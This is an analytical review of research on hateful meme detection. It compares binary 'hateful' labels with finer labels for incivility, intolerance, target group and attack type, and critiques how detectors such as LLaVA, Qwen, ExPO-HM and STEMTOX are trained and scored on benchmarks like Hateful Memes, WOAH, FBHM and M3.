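The most useful comparison would be between verdicts rather than between the two kappas. Researchers could turn each person's fine labels into a verdict with a fixed rule, for example that an attack on a listed group by exclusion counts as hateful, and check whether two people's computed verdicts match more often than the verdicts they gave directly. If so, the fine labels would be worth having even with a lower kappa, because the disagreements would mostly concern details that don't affect the decision. If the computed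 verdicts matched less often, annotators would do better to answer the yes-or-no question directly and add details afterwards.

Some annotators should also label the same memes again a month later. Anyone who changes their answer was probably guessing, but if two people differ and neither changes their answer, the disagreement is real. With annotators from several countries, researchers could then see whether these stable disagreements are about what a meme depicts or about what counts as hate.

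## What a binary label leaves out, and whether finer labels train better models

Finer labels are worth collecting only if they record something that a binary label leaves out. To check for this, Herrmann and colleagues drew 2,030 memes at random from Hateful Memes, about a fifth of the dataset, and labelled each one for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism). Each meme also kept its binary label from 2020, so the old and new labels can be compared meme by meme.

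The team then trained the same models on the old label, the new labels, and both. Training on both gave the best test scores, but it's much less clear that this was because the new labels were finer.

### What "hateful" records

| Tone and content | Share of memes | Labelled hateful in 2020 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 50% | 4% |
| Uncivil but tolerant | 13% | 20% |
| Civil but intolerant | 6% | 60% |
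| Uncivil and intolerant | 31% | nearly 90% |

The last column is calculated from other percentages that Herrmann and colleagues give. Those percentages are rounded, so the 60% could be off by about ten points.

To find out what the binary label measures, the team tried to reproduce it from the new labels with four simple rules. Calling a meme hateful whenever it is intolerant matches the original label for 89% of memes, with a phi coefficient (the correlation between two yes-or-no labels) of 0.76. Requiring both intolerance and incivility gives 88% and 0.73, requiring at least one of the two gives 81% and 0.65, and using incivility alone gives 80% and 0.59.

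The 2020 labels matched the study's intolerance labels on 89% of memes, and the study's two experts agreed with each other about intolerance on 90%. The 2020 labels therefore record intolerance about as well as a second expert would.

Tone still had some effect on whether annotators called a meme hateful. The estimates above suggest that they gave that label to about 60% of civil intolerant memes and nearly 90% of uncivil intolerant ones, although Herrmann and colleagues conclude that incivility does not independently drive the label. In the team's own regression, vulgar language and personal attacks also moderately raised the odds of a "hateful" label, even after controlling for intolerance. The corridor meme, "They get treated first. We wait.", is civil but intolerant. In the binary labels used to train a detector, about four in ten memes of this kind are marked harmless.

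### The political exception

The match with intolerance is also uneven. This table leaves out one kind of intolerance with only six memes.

| Kind of intolerance | Memes | Labelled hateful in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 208 | 92% |
| Religious intolerance | 186 | 91% |
| Gender and sexual intolerance | 153 | 92% |
| Offensive stereotypes | 70 | 91% |
| Political intolerance | 63 | 35% |
| Ableism | 58 | 95% |
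| Violent threats | 40 | 85% |
| None (tolerant) | 1,278 | 8% |

Political intolerance means delegitimising opposing political views or calling for the elimination of political actors. Annotators called 35% of politically intolerant memes hateful, the same share as in the whole sample, so the phi coefficient between the two labels is zero. They still called these memes hateful more often than tolerant memes, for which the share was only 8%. Some of the 35% probably also attack a protected group, since a meme can have several kinds of intolerance. The sample has only 63 politically intolerant memes, so the true share that is hateful could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 47%.

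In the table, the binary label captures around nine in ten attacks on race, religion, gender or disability, so finer labels would add little for anyone who only wants to detect them. Political opinion isn't on Kiela and colleagues' list of protected categories, so the annotators were right to leave most of the political memes out.

The same table is a warning to anyone who takes "hateful" to mean harmful to democratic debate. A detector trained on this label classifies both a joke about a cat and a call to eliminate the other party's politicians as "not hateful". Herrmann and colleagues complain that neither the benchmark's documentation nor the models trained on it indicate that political intolerance is excluded. This is true of the models but a little unfair to the documentation, which lists the protected categories. The researchers also accept that the exclusion can be defensible. Their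 definition of political intolerance is broad enough to cover a good deal of satire, which many platforms would want to keep.

About 140 memes in the sample are intolerant but not labelled hateful. About 41 of those are politically intolerant, so politics explains only part of the mismatch. Excluding political intolerance from the hateful label would affect far more memes in a collection about an election.

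### Four ways to train

Herrmann and colleagues fine-tuned two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. They used compressed versions of the models and trained small add-on layers. The finely labelled set had 1,420 memes for training and 407 for testing. They also tested every model on labels it had not been trained on, to see whether training on one kind of label helps a model predict the other.

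The table gives accuracy on the test memes, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

| Training labels | Scored on "hateful" | Scored on "intolerant" | Scored on "uncivil" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| Hateful only | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| Intolerant and uncivil | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| All three | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.82 |

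Qwen learned intolerance at least as well from the "hateful" label (0.78) as from the "intolerant" label (0.76), which fits the close match between the two labels. But it scored seven points lower on incivility after training on "hateful" alone, so the binary label loses information about tone.

Joint training on all three labels gave the best result in every column. Qwen's score on "hateful" rose from 0.77 to 0.82, above the 0.80 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored without any training on these memes. But five points is only about 20 of the 407 memes, and each of Qwen's scores has a margin of error of about four points.

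Results also vary with the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Herrmann and colleagues repeated their best settings with five seeds and scored the models on the validation set, which has only about 200 memes. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Question and training labels | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, trained on that label only | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.65 (0.15) |
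| Hateful, trained on all three | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.09) |
| Intolerant, trained on the two finer labels | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.08) |
| Intolerant, trained on all three | 0.75 (0.02) | 0.69 (0.09) |

Joint training looks much less effective on these averages. Qwen's gain on "hateful" shrinks to three points, much smaller than the spread between runs, and its accuracy on intolerance falls by seven points. Part of the spread comes from answers that the scoring software couldn't read, which made up 15% of Qwen's answers after binary training and 12% after joint training.

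LLaVA's nine-point gain is too large to dismiss as luck, and it is the study's best evidence that the extra labels help. But LLaVA started from a very low score. A model that always answered "neutral" would score about 0.65, so on average LLaVA had learned nothing useful from the binary label. The finer labels may have fixed a failed training run, which is less impressive than improving a good detector.

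### The misses behind an accuracy of 0.73

LLaVA missed 75% of the hateful memes in the test set, finding roughly 36 of about 143. Its accuracy on "hateful" was still 0.73, because most of the 407 test memes are not hateful and it wrongly flagged only about 3 of those 264. Qwen was less extreme, missing 58% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagging 4% of the others.

Herrmann and colleagues measure this imbalance by subtracting the false positive rate from the false negative rate. The difference was 0.74 on "hateful" and 0.42 on "intolerant" for LLaVA, and 0.54 and 0.28 for Qwen. They conclude that models trained with finer labels are less likely to miss harmful content.

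The comparison doesn't support that conclusion by itself, because both the question and the training changed. Intolerance may be easier to spot, or the models may use the word "intolerant" more readily than "hateful". Qwen's figures are also inconsistent. With 37% of memes intolerant, its reported error rates on intolerance of 9% and 36% imply an accuracy of 0.81, which matches the jointly trained model rather than the model trained only on the finer labels, which scored 0.76.

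A fairer test would score every model on "hateful". The published accuracy and weighted F1 (the F1 scores for "hateful" and "neutral", averaged in proportion to the number of memes) are enough to estimate the missing error rates:

| Model and training labels | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, hateful only (reported) | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA, intolerant and uncivil (estimate) | 58% | 10% |
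| LLaVA, all three (estimate) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen, hateful only (reported) | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen, intolerant and uncivil (estimate) | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen, all three (estimate) | 40% | 6% |

Rounding could change the estimated miss rates by ten points or more, but each would still be below the miss rate of the same model trained on "hateful" alone. So the claim about error balance holds, at least for these runs.

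After training on the finer labels alone, both models caught more hateful memes but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones, and neither became more accurate. A platform could get a similar trade-off without new labels by lowering the model's threshold for flagging. Only joint training seems to have done better than this, most clearly for Qwen, which missed far fewer hateful memes and flagged almost no additional harmless ones. However, Qwen's results also varied the most between seeds, which makes this gain less certain.

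### More labels, or finer ones?

Joint training gives a model three labels to learn from for each meme instead of one. Any extra information about a meme might help, even if it doesn't describe the harm in finer detail, and Herrmann and colleagues did not control for this.

*STEMTOX* improved classification by using another kind of information, the tags that users attach to memes. Its dataset, ToxicTags, has 6,300 memes from the meme-sharing site Imgflip, with user tags such as "hitler", "9/11" and "school shooting". *STEMTOX* trained PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google, to write a meme's tags as well as classify it. Macro-F1 rose from 60.85 to 72.55 for classifying memes as toxic or normal, and from 42.78 to 64.66 for classifying them as hateful, dangerous, offensive or normal.

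Most of this gain comes from the tags. STEMTOX also reads the network in an unusual way, using the layer with the most certain prediction for each word. But when it used only the last layer, as is normal, learning the tags still raised the score for telling toxic from normal from 61.52 to 70.48.

Users had written the tags for their own purposes, so the researchers needed no annotators and only had to clean the tags. The tags don't label harm, but many name the person, group or event that a meme is about, which is close to a target label. The result could therefore mean that any additional task makes the model use more of the information in a meme, or that the model specifically needed to learn what the meme is about.

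STEMTOX also did well on Hateful Memes, with an accuracy of 78.4% against 75.1% for the best of four older systems. That dataset has no user tags, so a model trained on ToxicTags supplied them. Without a run that left the tags out, we can't tell how much of the 3.3-point gain came from the tags.

Herrmann and colleagues took their approach from *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022), a study of 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration. Ten trained students labelled the tweets for four kinds of incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two kinds of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). Bianchi's team then tested its models on two older collections labelled only as hateful or not, counting a tweet as hateful if the model predicted discrimination, hostility or intolerance in general.

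On HateEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women, these models had a macro-F1 of 0.63 to 0.65. A model trained on HateEval's own binary labels had scored 0.52, although models usually do best on the dataset they were trained on. On the 421 sentences about immigration in HateCheck, a set written to expose weaknesses in detectors, the best of the new models only tied with an older one at 0.71.

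Herrmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that multi-label schemes improve performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Bianchi and colleagues also used a large new dataset about immigration, and their annotators met to settle every disagreement. Any of these differences could explain the higher score on HateEval. They could easily have tested the labels' effect by merging the six labels into "hateful" or "not hateful", training on the same tweets and checking whether the score fell. They also warn that the datasets define hate differently, so the results may not be perfectly comparable.

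Finer labels can also leave too few examples of each to train on. The students originally marked hateful speech, dehumanization, serious threats and threats to democracy separately, but each was too rare even in 40,000 tweets, so the team merged them into "hostility".

### ExPO-HM: fine labels first, verdict second

The most detailed tests of when finer labels help come from ExPO-HM, a system Mei and colleagues built to explain a meme before judging it. It uses Mathias and colleagues' labels for attack type and targeted group, and its training imitates how companies train moderators.

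Training starts with a warm-up in which the prompt contains a "policy manual", a list of every attack type or protected category with a one-line definition, and the model learns to pick the right ones. Next, the model makes several attempts at explaining each meme, and training rewards the better ones, as HarmTrace's does. In the first half of this stage, the model answers only questions about attack types and groups. In the second half, half of the questions ask whether the meme is hateful.

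A last component rewards explanations that lead to a firm and correct decision. Mei and colleagues measure firmness by the entropy of the decision $d$, given the meme $x$ and the explanation $e$:

$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_d p(d \mid e, x)\,\log p(d \mid e, x)$$

Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads probability evenly across the answers. A correct answer gets the full bonus of 0.2 if the model gave it a probability of at least 98.7%, and the bonus shrinks to zero as that probability falls to 89%. A wrong answer loses 0.05 if the model gave it a very high probability, but gets a bonus if the model was uncertain. The basic reward for a correct verdict is 1, so the model can never gain by being wrong on purpose.

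Mei and colleagues added the components one at a time. The scores are F1 on Hateful Memes, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Hateful or not | Attack type | Group attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-label warm-up, then standard rewards | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |
| With definitions in the warm-up | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| With fine questions before the verdict | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| With the reward for firm, correct decisions | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

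The hateful-or-not score rises by 6.6 points, but all four versions had the same fine labels. The improvement comes from using those labels better and from a reward that needs no new annotation. Adding definitions alone, which need writing only once, raised the attack-type score by almost ten points.

A second experiment varied the labels used in the warm-up. All the models then went through the same further training, so the right-hand column shows how each warm-up affected the final results.

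| Warm-up material | Hateful or not, after warm-up | Hateful or not, after all training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| Binary labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Explanations written by people | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Fine labels | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Fine labels with definitions | 74.3 | 81.1 |

In Mei and colleagues' experiments, binary labels beat plain fine labels at producing a verdict after the warm-up. After the later training, fine labels were ahead by more than five points, and the binary warm-up had almost no benefit. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded for its reasoning needs concepts such as "dehumanizing" or "exclusion", which a yes-or-no label doesn't supply. Explanations written by people did no better than fine labels with definitions, though they take longer to produce than ticking labels on a list.

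Even this comparison doesn't include a model trained without fine labels, because every row used them in later training. The closest comparison of that kind is with RA-HMD, an earlier detector by some of the same authors, which gives its verdict directly. ExPO-HM beat it on all three datasets, by 0.9 points on Hateful Memes, 1.3 on MAMI and 0.9 on PrideMM, but each gap is smaller than the margin of error for a test set of that size. A well-designed binary detector does nearly as well when only the verdict matters.

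ExPO-HM's clearer advantage is that it also gives the attack type, the group targeted and an explanation. People rated the explanations' helpfulness at only 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means usable only with major edits. The same system without the new components scored 1.6.

Fine labels also didn't solve the problem of politely worded hostility. One meme that ExPO-HM missed says that the United States let in 19 men it should not have, a reference to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The model failed to connect the date with hostility to immigrants. Understanding the corridor meme takes the same kind of inference, with even fewer clues.

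### Equal money, same test

According to Alam and colleagues, the winner of the hateful-or-not task at ArGuard trained its text models on both the binary label and the ten finer labels. But those models supplied only 15% of the final score. The other 85% came from vision-language models that did much better, so the win is very weak evidence about the value of the finer labels.

*SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* points out that the finer labels in that dataset also nearly determine the binary label. A model that learns both is therefore largely learning the same thing twice. Herrmann and colleagues' incivility label is more promising as an extra training label because it varies within both the hateful and the harmless memes.

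An experiment to settle the matter would have to hold the annotation budget constant. Suppose that a binary label takes one minute and a binary label with finer ones takes two. For 4,000 minutes of work, researchers could then buy either 4,000 memes with a binary label or 2,000 memes with both. They would train the same model on four sets:

| Training set | Memes | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
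| Binary labels, large set | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Binary and finer labels | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Binary labels, small set | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Binary labels and shuffled finer labels | 2,000 | none extra |

The finer labels help if the model trained with them beats the one trained on the small binary set, and they are worth the cost of annotation if it also beats the one trained on the large binary set. The shuffled labels, taken at random from other memes, test whether any additional task would have worked as well.

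The researchers would test all four models on the same memes, labelled hateful or not by annotators who had not worked on the training sets. They would set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags the same share of harmless memes, say 5%, and then compare how many hateful memes each model misses. Otherwise, a model could miss fewer hateful memes just by flagging more memes overall.

They would also need to train each model perhaps ten times. Khelili and Abdeli reran their ArGuard system with the same seed and found that a different variant scored best. They treat even a 4.6-point gap between single runs as only suggestive. The test set should also be larger than 407 memes. If two models differ by three points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the memes, a test set needs about 1,300 memes to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

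A first version would need hardly any new annotation. Hateful Memes has binary labels for 8,500 training memes, and Mathias and colleagues have already labelled the hateful ones by target group and type of attack. Researchers would only have to time annotators on a sample to find out how long each kind of label takes.

Finer labels have a fair chance of training better models than binary labels on the same budget. In Herrmann and colleagues' tests, Qwen's accuracy on "hateful" levelled off well before it had seen all the available memes, and LLaVA's barely changed with the amount of data. If adding more memes with binary labels helps so little, the money may be better spent on labelling each meme in more detail. Rare categories are an exception. Only 63 of the 2,030 memes were politically intolerant, and labelling the other 1,967 in more detail wouldn't give a model any more examples of political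 intolerance.

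## How finer labels change the evaluation of models

Researchers can use finer labels to test a model even if they trained it on binary ones. They then have to make choices that a binary test doesn't require, such as how to average over the labels and how much credit to give for a near miss. These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### How a baseline scored 0.70 without reading a meme

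In the WOAH competition, teams had to predict which group a hateful meme attacks and how. Mathias and colleagues scored a baseline that labelled every meme "no category". Its AUROC was 0.70 for groups and 0.72 for attack types, although a system that can't distinguish between memes should score 0.5.

The averaging explains the difference. Each of the 1,000 test memes needs six yes-or-no answers, one for each of the five groups and one for "no category". Of the 6,000 correct answers, 1,042 are "yes": 520 for the memes that aren't hateful, and 522 for the groups attacked in the other 480. A micro-average pools all 6,000. The baseline answers "yes" 1,000 times. It gets 520 of the 1,042 true labels (0.499) and wrongly gives 480 of the 4,958 false ones (0.097). A system that uses only two scores, yes and no, has a curve with a single corner, and the area under it is

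$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.499 - 0.097}{2} = 0.70$$

The same calculation gives 0.72 for attack types. Under a macro-average the baseline would score 0.50 on every label, and so 0.50 overall.

Two hypothetical systems help interpret the rest of the leaderboard. The first gives every meme the same scores, ordered by how common each label is in the training set. The second always classifies a meme correctly as hateful or not but cannot detect whom it attacks or how, so it also ranks the groups and attack types by frequency.

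| System | Group attacked | Attack type |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no category" | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Imaginary: same scores for every meme | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VisualBERT baseline | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Stockholm University, picture and text | 0.865 | 0.890 |
| Stockholm University, text only | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| Queen Mary University of London | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| University of Duisburg-Essen | 0.914 | – |
| Imaginary: perfect verdict, no idea of group or attack | 0.94 | 0.95 |

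Every real system scores between the two imaginary ones, so the leaderboard doesn't show that any of them could tell an attack on a religion from an attack on women. A macro-average would only partly fix this. The second imaginary system would still score 0.83 on groups, because recognising harmless memes raises its score on every label. That score would drop to 0.50 only if the organisers tested the five group labels on the hateful memes alone.

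*Racist or Sexist Meme?* (Zia, Castro and Tyson, 2021), from the Queen Mary team, reports much higher AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97 in its abstract and puts the blind-test results of 0.90 and 0.91 in a footnote. The higher figures come from 540 validation memes, because the test labels weren't public when the paper was written. A high score is also easier to get on those memes, because about 63% of them are not hateful, compared with 52% of the test memes. The "no category" baseline would score 0.77 on them for groups, instead of 0.70. The team also compared eight combinations of inputs on the same memes and quoted the best, which raised the reported scores a little more.

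Zia and colleagues' scores for each label are more informative than either AUROC. Their system found 15 of the 17 validation memes that attack disabled people but only 31 of the 63 that attack a race. It missed more than two thirds of the memes that claim a group is inferior, despite the AUROC of 0.97 for attack types. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

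### Credit for a near miss

A test with 22 propaganda techniques has to treat some mistakes as worse than others, or else confusing smears with name calling costs as much as confusing smears with slogans. The organisers of SemEval-2024 used hierarchical F1 for this, and Meguellati and colleagues kept it for their 2025 experiments on the same memes. Before comparing a system's answer with the annotators', the measure adds every label that stands above each technique in the hierarchy. If $\hat{P}$ is the system's enlarged set and $\hat{T}$ the annotators', then

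$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{P} \cap \hat{T}|}{|\hat{P}|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{P} \cap \hat{T}|}{|\hat{T}|}$$

with the counts summed over all the memes.

Peskine, Troncy and Papotti (2024), in *EURECOM at SemEval-2024 Task 4*, confirm that smears and name calling sit side by side under "ad hominem", which belongs to "ethos". Suppose that a meme's only technique is smears:

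| System's answer | Labels counted | Ordinary F1 | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smears | smears, ad hominem, ethos | 1 | 1 |
| Ad hominem | ad hominem, ethos | 0 | 0.80 |
| Name calling | name calling, ad hominem, ethos | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ethos | ethos | 0 | 0.50 |
| Repetition | repetition, logos | 0 | 0 |

Name calling scores two thirds because two of its three labels are right. The vaguer answer "ad hominem" scores higher because none of its labels are wrong. On a single meme like this one, a system choosing between smears and name calling should name the more likely label only if it gives that label a probability above 40%. Below that, "ad hominem" has the higher expected score.

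The credit also depends on how many levels each branch of the tree has. Repetition and obfuscation are both directly under "logos", so confusing them earns only 0.50. That mistake is no worse than confusing smears with name calling, which earns more because those labels are on a branch with more levels.

The two ways of scoring can give very different results. Peskine and colleagues' combined system had a hierarchical F1 of 0.675 on the validation memes, but the plain average of its F1 scores for the 20 techniques was 0.48. It scored 0.81 and 0.74 for the higher labels "ethos" and "ad hominem", but 0.58 for smears and 0.44 for doubt. Training a system to predict the higher labels can also help it gain partial credit. When the team trained a basic BERT model to output the eight higher labels as well as the techniques, its score rose from 0.612 to 0.629 on the same training data.

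Partial credit is reasonable when annotators themselves struggle to separate two techniques, as they did with name calling and loaded language in UkrMeme. But nobody should read 0.675 as "about two thirds of the techniques right". (UkrMeme's own scores were micro-averages of this measure, so the common techniques also dominated them.)

### Twelve examples of exclusion

The WOAH test set has 209 dehumanizing memes but only 12 that call for exclusion, nearly as few as the ten in Kiela and colleagues' validation set. A model that finds 6 of the 12 has a recall of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 75%.

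A second model might find the same 6 exclusion memes and 3 more, for a recall of 75%. This large gain could be due to chance, because if the two models were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same model one time in four. A macro-average still gives these 12 memes as much influence as the 209.

Measuring recall for exclusion to within ten percentage points either way would take nearly 100 examples, or about 8,000 test memes at the rate of 12 per 1,000. It would take less work to search for exclusion memes and score them separately from the main test set. Without such a test, researchers should print the counts beside the percentages. Zia and colleagues' system had perfect precision and recall for exclusion, but on eight memes. A system that misses 30% of such memes would still find all eight about one time in seventeen.

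### Same accuracy, different victims

In an invented example, two detectors are tested on 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes. Each hateful meme attacks one group. Each detector wrongly flags 50 of the harmless memes.

| | Hateful memes | Model A finds | Model B finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a race | 200 | 160 (80%) | 190 (95%) |
| Attacks on a religion | 200 | 160 (80%) | 190 (95%) |
| Attacks on disabled people | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
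| All hateful memes | 500 | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | | 85% | 85% |

A binary test can't tell the two models apart, because even their recall over all hateful memes is identical. That recall would expose a model like LLaVA, which reached an accuracy of 0.73 in Herrmann and colleagues' study while missing most of the hate. The group labels show that Model B misses most of the hateful memes that target disabled people. The difference between 80% and 20% on 100 memes is far too large to be due to chance.

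False alarms can be just as uneven across groups. A detector might flag ordinary jokes by Muslims about Ramadan but not jokes about Christmas. Mathias and colleagues' labels can't be used to measure this, because their moderators recorded groups only for the hateful memes. Annotators would also have to record which groups the harmless memes mention.

### Correct answers supplied, or not

In some tests, a model decides in separate steps whether a meme is hateful, whom it attacks and how. Researchers can give the model the correct answer to each earlier step or have it rely on its own answers. In the second case mistakes accumulate, as they do when every field of a Meme3W record has to be right. If a model catches 80% of hateful memes, names the right group for 75% of those, and then gets the attack type right for 70% of the remainder, it gets all three steps right for only 42% of hateful memes.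 The separate scores help an engineer decide which step to improve, but the combined score is closer to what a moderator would experience. On IRON-Meme, Gemini scored 13 points lower on roles when it had to work out the identities itself.

The choice between binary and finer labels can reverse a ranking of models. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* tests models on M3, a set of 2,455 memes from X, the message board 4chan and the Chinese network Weibo, with eight categories of hate. Judging by the meme alone, Gemini 3 found only 41.7% of the hateful memes, yet its average recall for the categories was 85.6%. It could hardly have scored that high unless the researchers also scored its categories on memes it had called normal, in effect giving it the correct answer to whether those memes were hateful.

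Scored that way, Gemini 3 beats OpenAI's older GPT-4o, choosing exactly the right set of categories for 33.2% of hateful memes against GPT-4o's 26.3%. But GPT-4o detected 80.1% of the hateful memes. If the memes each model detected were no easier to categorise than the ones it missed, GPT-4o would both detect and correctly categorise about 21% of hateful memes, and Gemini 3 about 14%.

### One joke, ten groups

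A test can use finer labels without requiring the model to predict them. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 basic memes and made ten versions of each, changing only the group: Muslims, Jews, Black people, White people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. The basic memes cover 25 "functionalities", or ways a meme can express hate or look hateful without being hateful. Some memes hide a slur in an equation, some say something kind and then announce that it is "opposite day", and some use hostile words to criticise people who hate.

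Models still classify memes only as "hateful" or "not hateful". But the researchers know which group each meme is about and which device it uses, so they can compare a model's answers on ten versions of the same joke. The design also solves the problem of rare groups and includes harmless memes about each group.

Two thirds of the 4,500 test memes are hateful, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. The first two rows of this table are calculated from the label counts.

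| Model | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | FBHM, accuracy (%) | FBHM, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 32.9 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 58.7 | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 56.6 | 52.4 |

Pixtral has the highest accuracy of the five models but the lowest macro-F1, because it labels nearly everything hateful. None of the five does much better than random guessing on macro-F1.

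Bhaskar and colleagues take this as proof that models rely on shortcuts specific to the usual datasets, such as associations with particular groups, but the table doesn't support that very well. Qwen scored about the same on FBHM whether or not it had been fine-tuned on Hateful Memes, so the fine-tuning can't have caused the failure. Another explanation is that these memes are unusually hard, since the researchers chose devices they expected models to mishandle. The labels seem sound, as an evaluator who reviewed 200 of the memes agreed with 94% of their labels.

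Results by type of meme are more useful than the overall score because they show errors that a single accuracy figure hides. With 32 examples in the prompt, versions of Qwen3-VL correctly classified only 24% to 36% of the harmless memes designed to look hateful, which is far worse than guessing. Many of these memes are counterspeech, so a platform that relied on such a model would remove posts that criticise hatred along with hateful ones.

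These breakdowns have their own sampling problem, because the test set's 180 or so memes per functionality come from only 18 basic memes on average, each in about ten versions. A model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too, so the effective sample size is closer to 18 than to 180.

The researchers then improved Qwen's score by adding a learned adjustment to its internal state at each layer, without changing its weights. They trained the adjustment on 500 memes made from 50 basic ones. Macro-F1 rose from 46.0 to 72.8 on FBHM, but only from 68.3 to 69.8 on Hateful Memes. Most of what the model learned was therefore probably specific to FBHM, such as its devices and its share of hateful memes. A big gain on a diagnostic test is weak evidence of a better detector unless scores also rise on other tests.

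### Right verdict, wrong reading

Suppose a detector flags the corridor meme ("They get treated first. We wait.") because it wrongly classifies the caption as mocking sick people. If the correct label is "hateful", the detector's output counts as correct in a binary test. A test that also requires a label for the targeted group would reveal the mistake, because the detector would output "disability" instead of "immigrants".

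In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found mistakes of this kind by reading models' explanations. They gave 500 memes from Hateful Memes to four older models and asked each for a verdict and a brief reason. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but gave a harmless part of the caption as the reason and left out the words "shooting range", which made the meme hateful. LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme, but quoted a phrase that wasn't in it.

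These are two examples, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Their systematic review covered the memes that the models got wrong, so it wasn't designed to find bad reasons behind correct verdicts. Reading the explanations for 100 randomly chosen correct verdicts would give a usable estimate. If 10 of the 100 were misreadings, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 17%.

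A model's explanation is also imperfect evidence of how it reached its decision. The explanation can be poor even if the model relied on the right features of the meme, or plausible even if it didn't.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested their best model without relying on explanations. They took 200 of its verdicts, covered parts of the picture or caption, and checked whether the verdict changed. For 84% of the hateful memes that the model had correctly flagged, no single covered part changed the verdict. They interpret this as a sign that the model deeply integrates picture and text. But the same was true of 62% of the harmless memes that it had wrongly flagged, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to covering. A stable verdict therefore doesn't show that the model read the meme correctly.

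Automatic scoring of the reasons has worked even less well. M3 includes a short reference reason for each hateful meme, such as "insult Black people". BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, gave all eight models between 95.9 and 97.8 out of 100, including a small LLaVA model that had called every meme hateful. Labels for the group and the attack are cruder than a written reason, but errors in them are much easier to count.

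### When the post is added

A moderator normally sees a meme together with the post it came in. M3 keeps the text of that post, so the researchers could test models with and without it. Extra context ought to help, but for category labels it did the opposite:

| Model | Hateful or not, accuracy (%): meme alone | With the post | Categories, macro-F1: meme alone | With the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
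| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.3 | 86.5 | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.8 | 86.0 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 85.5 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 76.7 | 77.1 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.2 | 74.8 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 59.7 |

Gemini 3 became clearly better at detecting hate, and the other models changed little or got worse. All six got worse at naming the category of hate. Two other models, both LLaVA, improved at naming the category, but the two have identical scores without the post on all five category measures, which suggests a copying error.

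*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* concludes that current models struggle to combine a meme with its post. That may be true, but the problem could also lie in the labels. The three AI annotators saw the post when they decided whether a meme was hateful. When they chose its category, they were given a prompt that left out the post and were instructed to go by the content of the image. People then reviewed the doubtful cases. If many category labels still describe the image alone, a model that used the post properly would lose points. Testing this would require annotators to label the same memes with and without the post, and researchers to score models on each version against the matching labels.

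Annotation may also have affected the ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the highest accuracy in the table, and it was one of the three annotators.

### Too many scores to rank?

A page of scores doesn't tell people which detector is best, because different models can lead on different measures. On M3, when models are given only the meme, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is first at detecting hate, GLM-4.1V is first at categories, and Gemini 3 is first when the test counts words shared with the reference reasons.

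Comparing models on more scores also makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. Comparing two equally good models on WOAH's five groups and seven attack types, with each of the 12 comparisons tested at the usual 5% significance level, gives about a 46% chance of at least one spurious difference, assuming the comparisons are independent.

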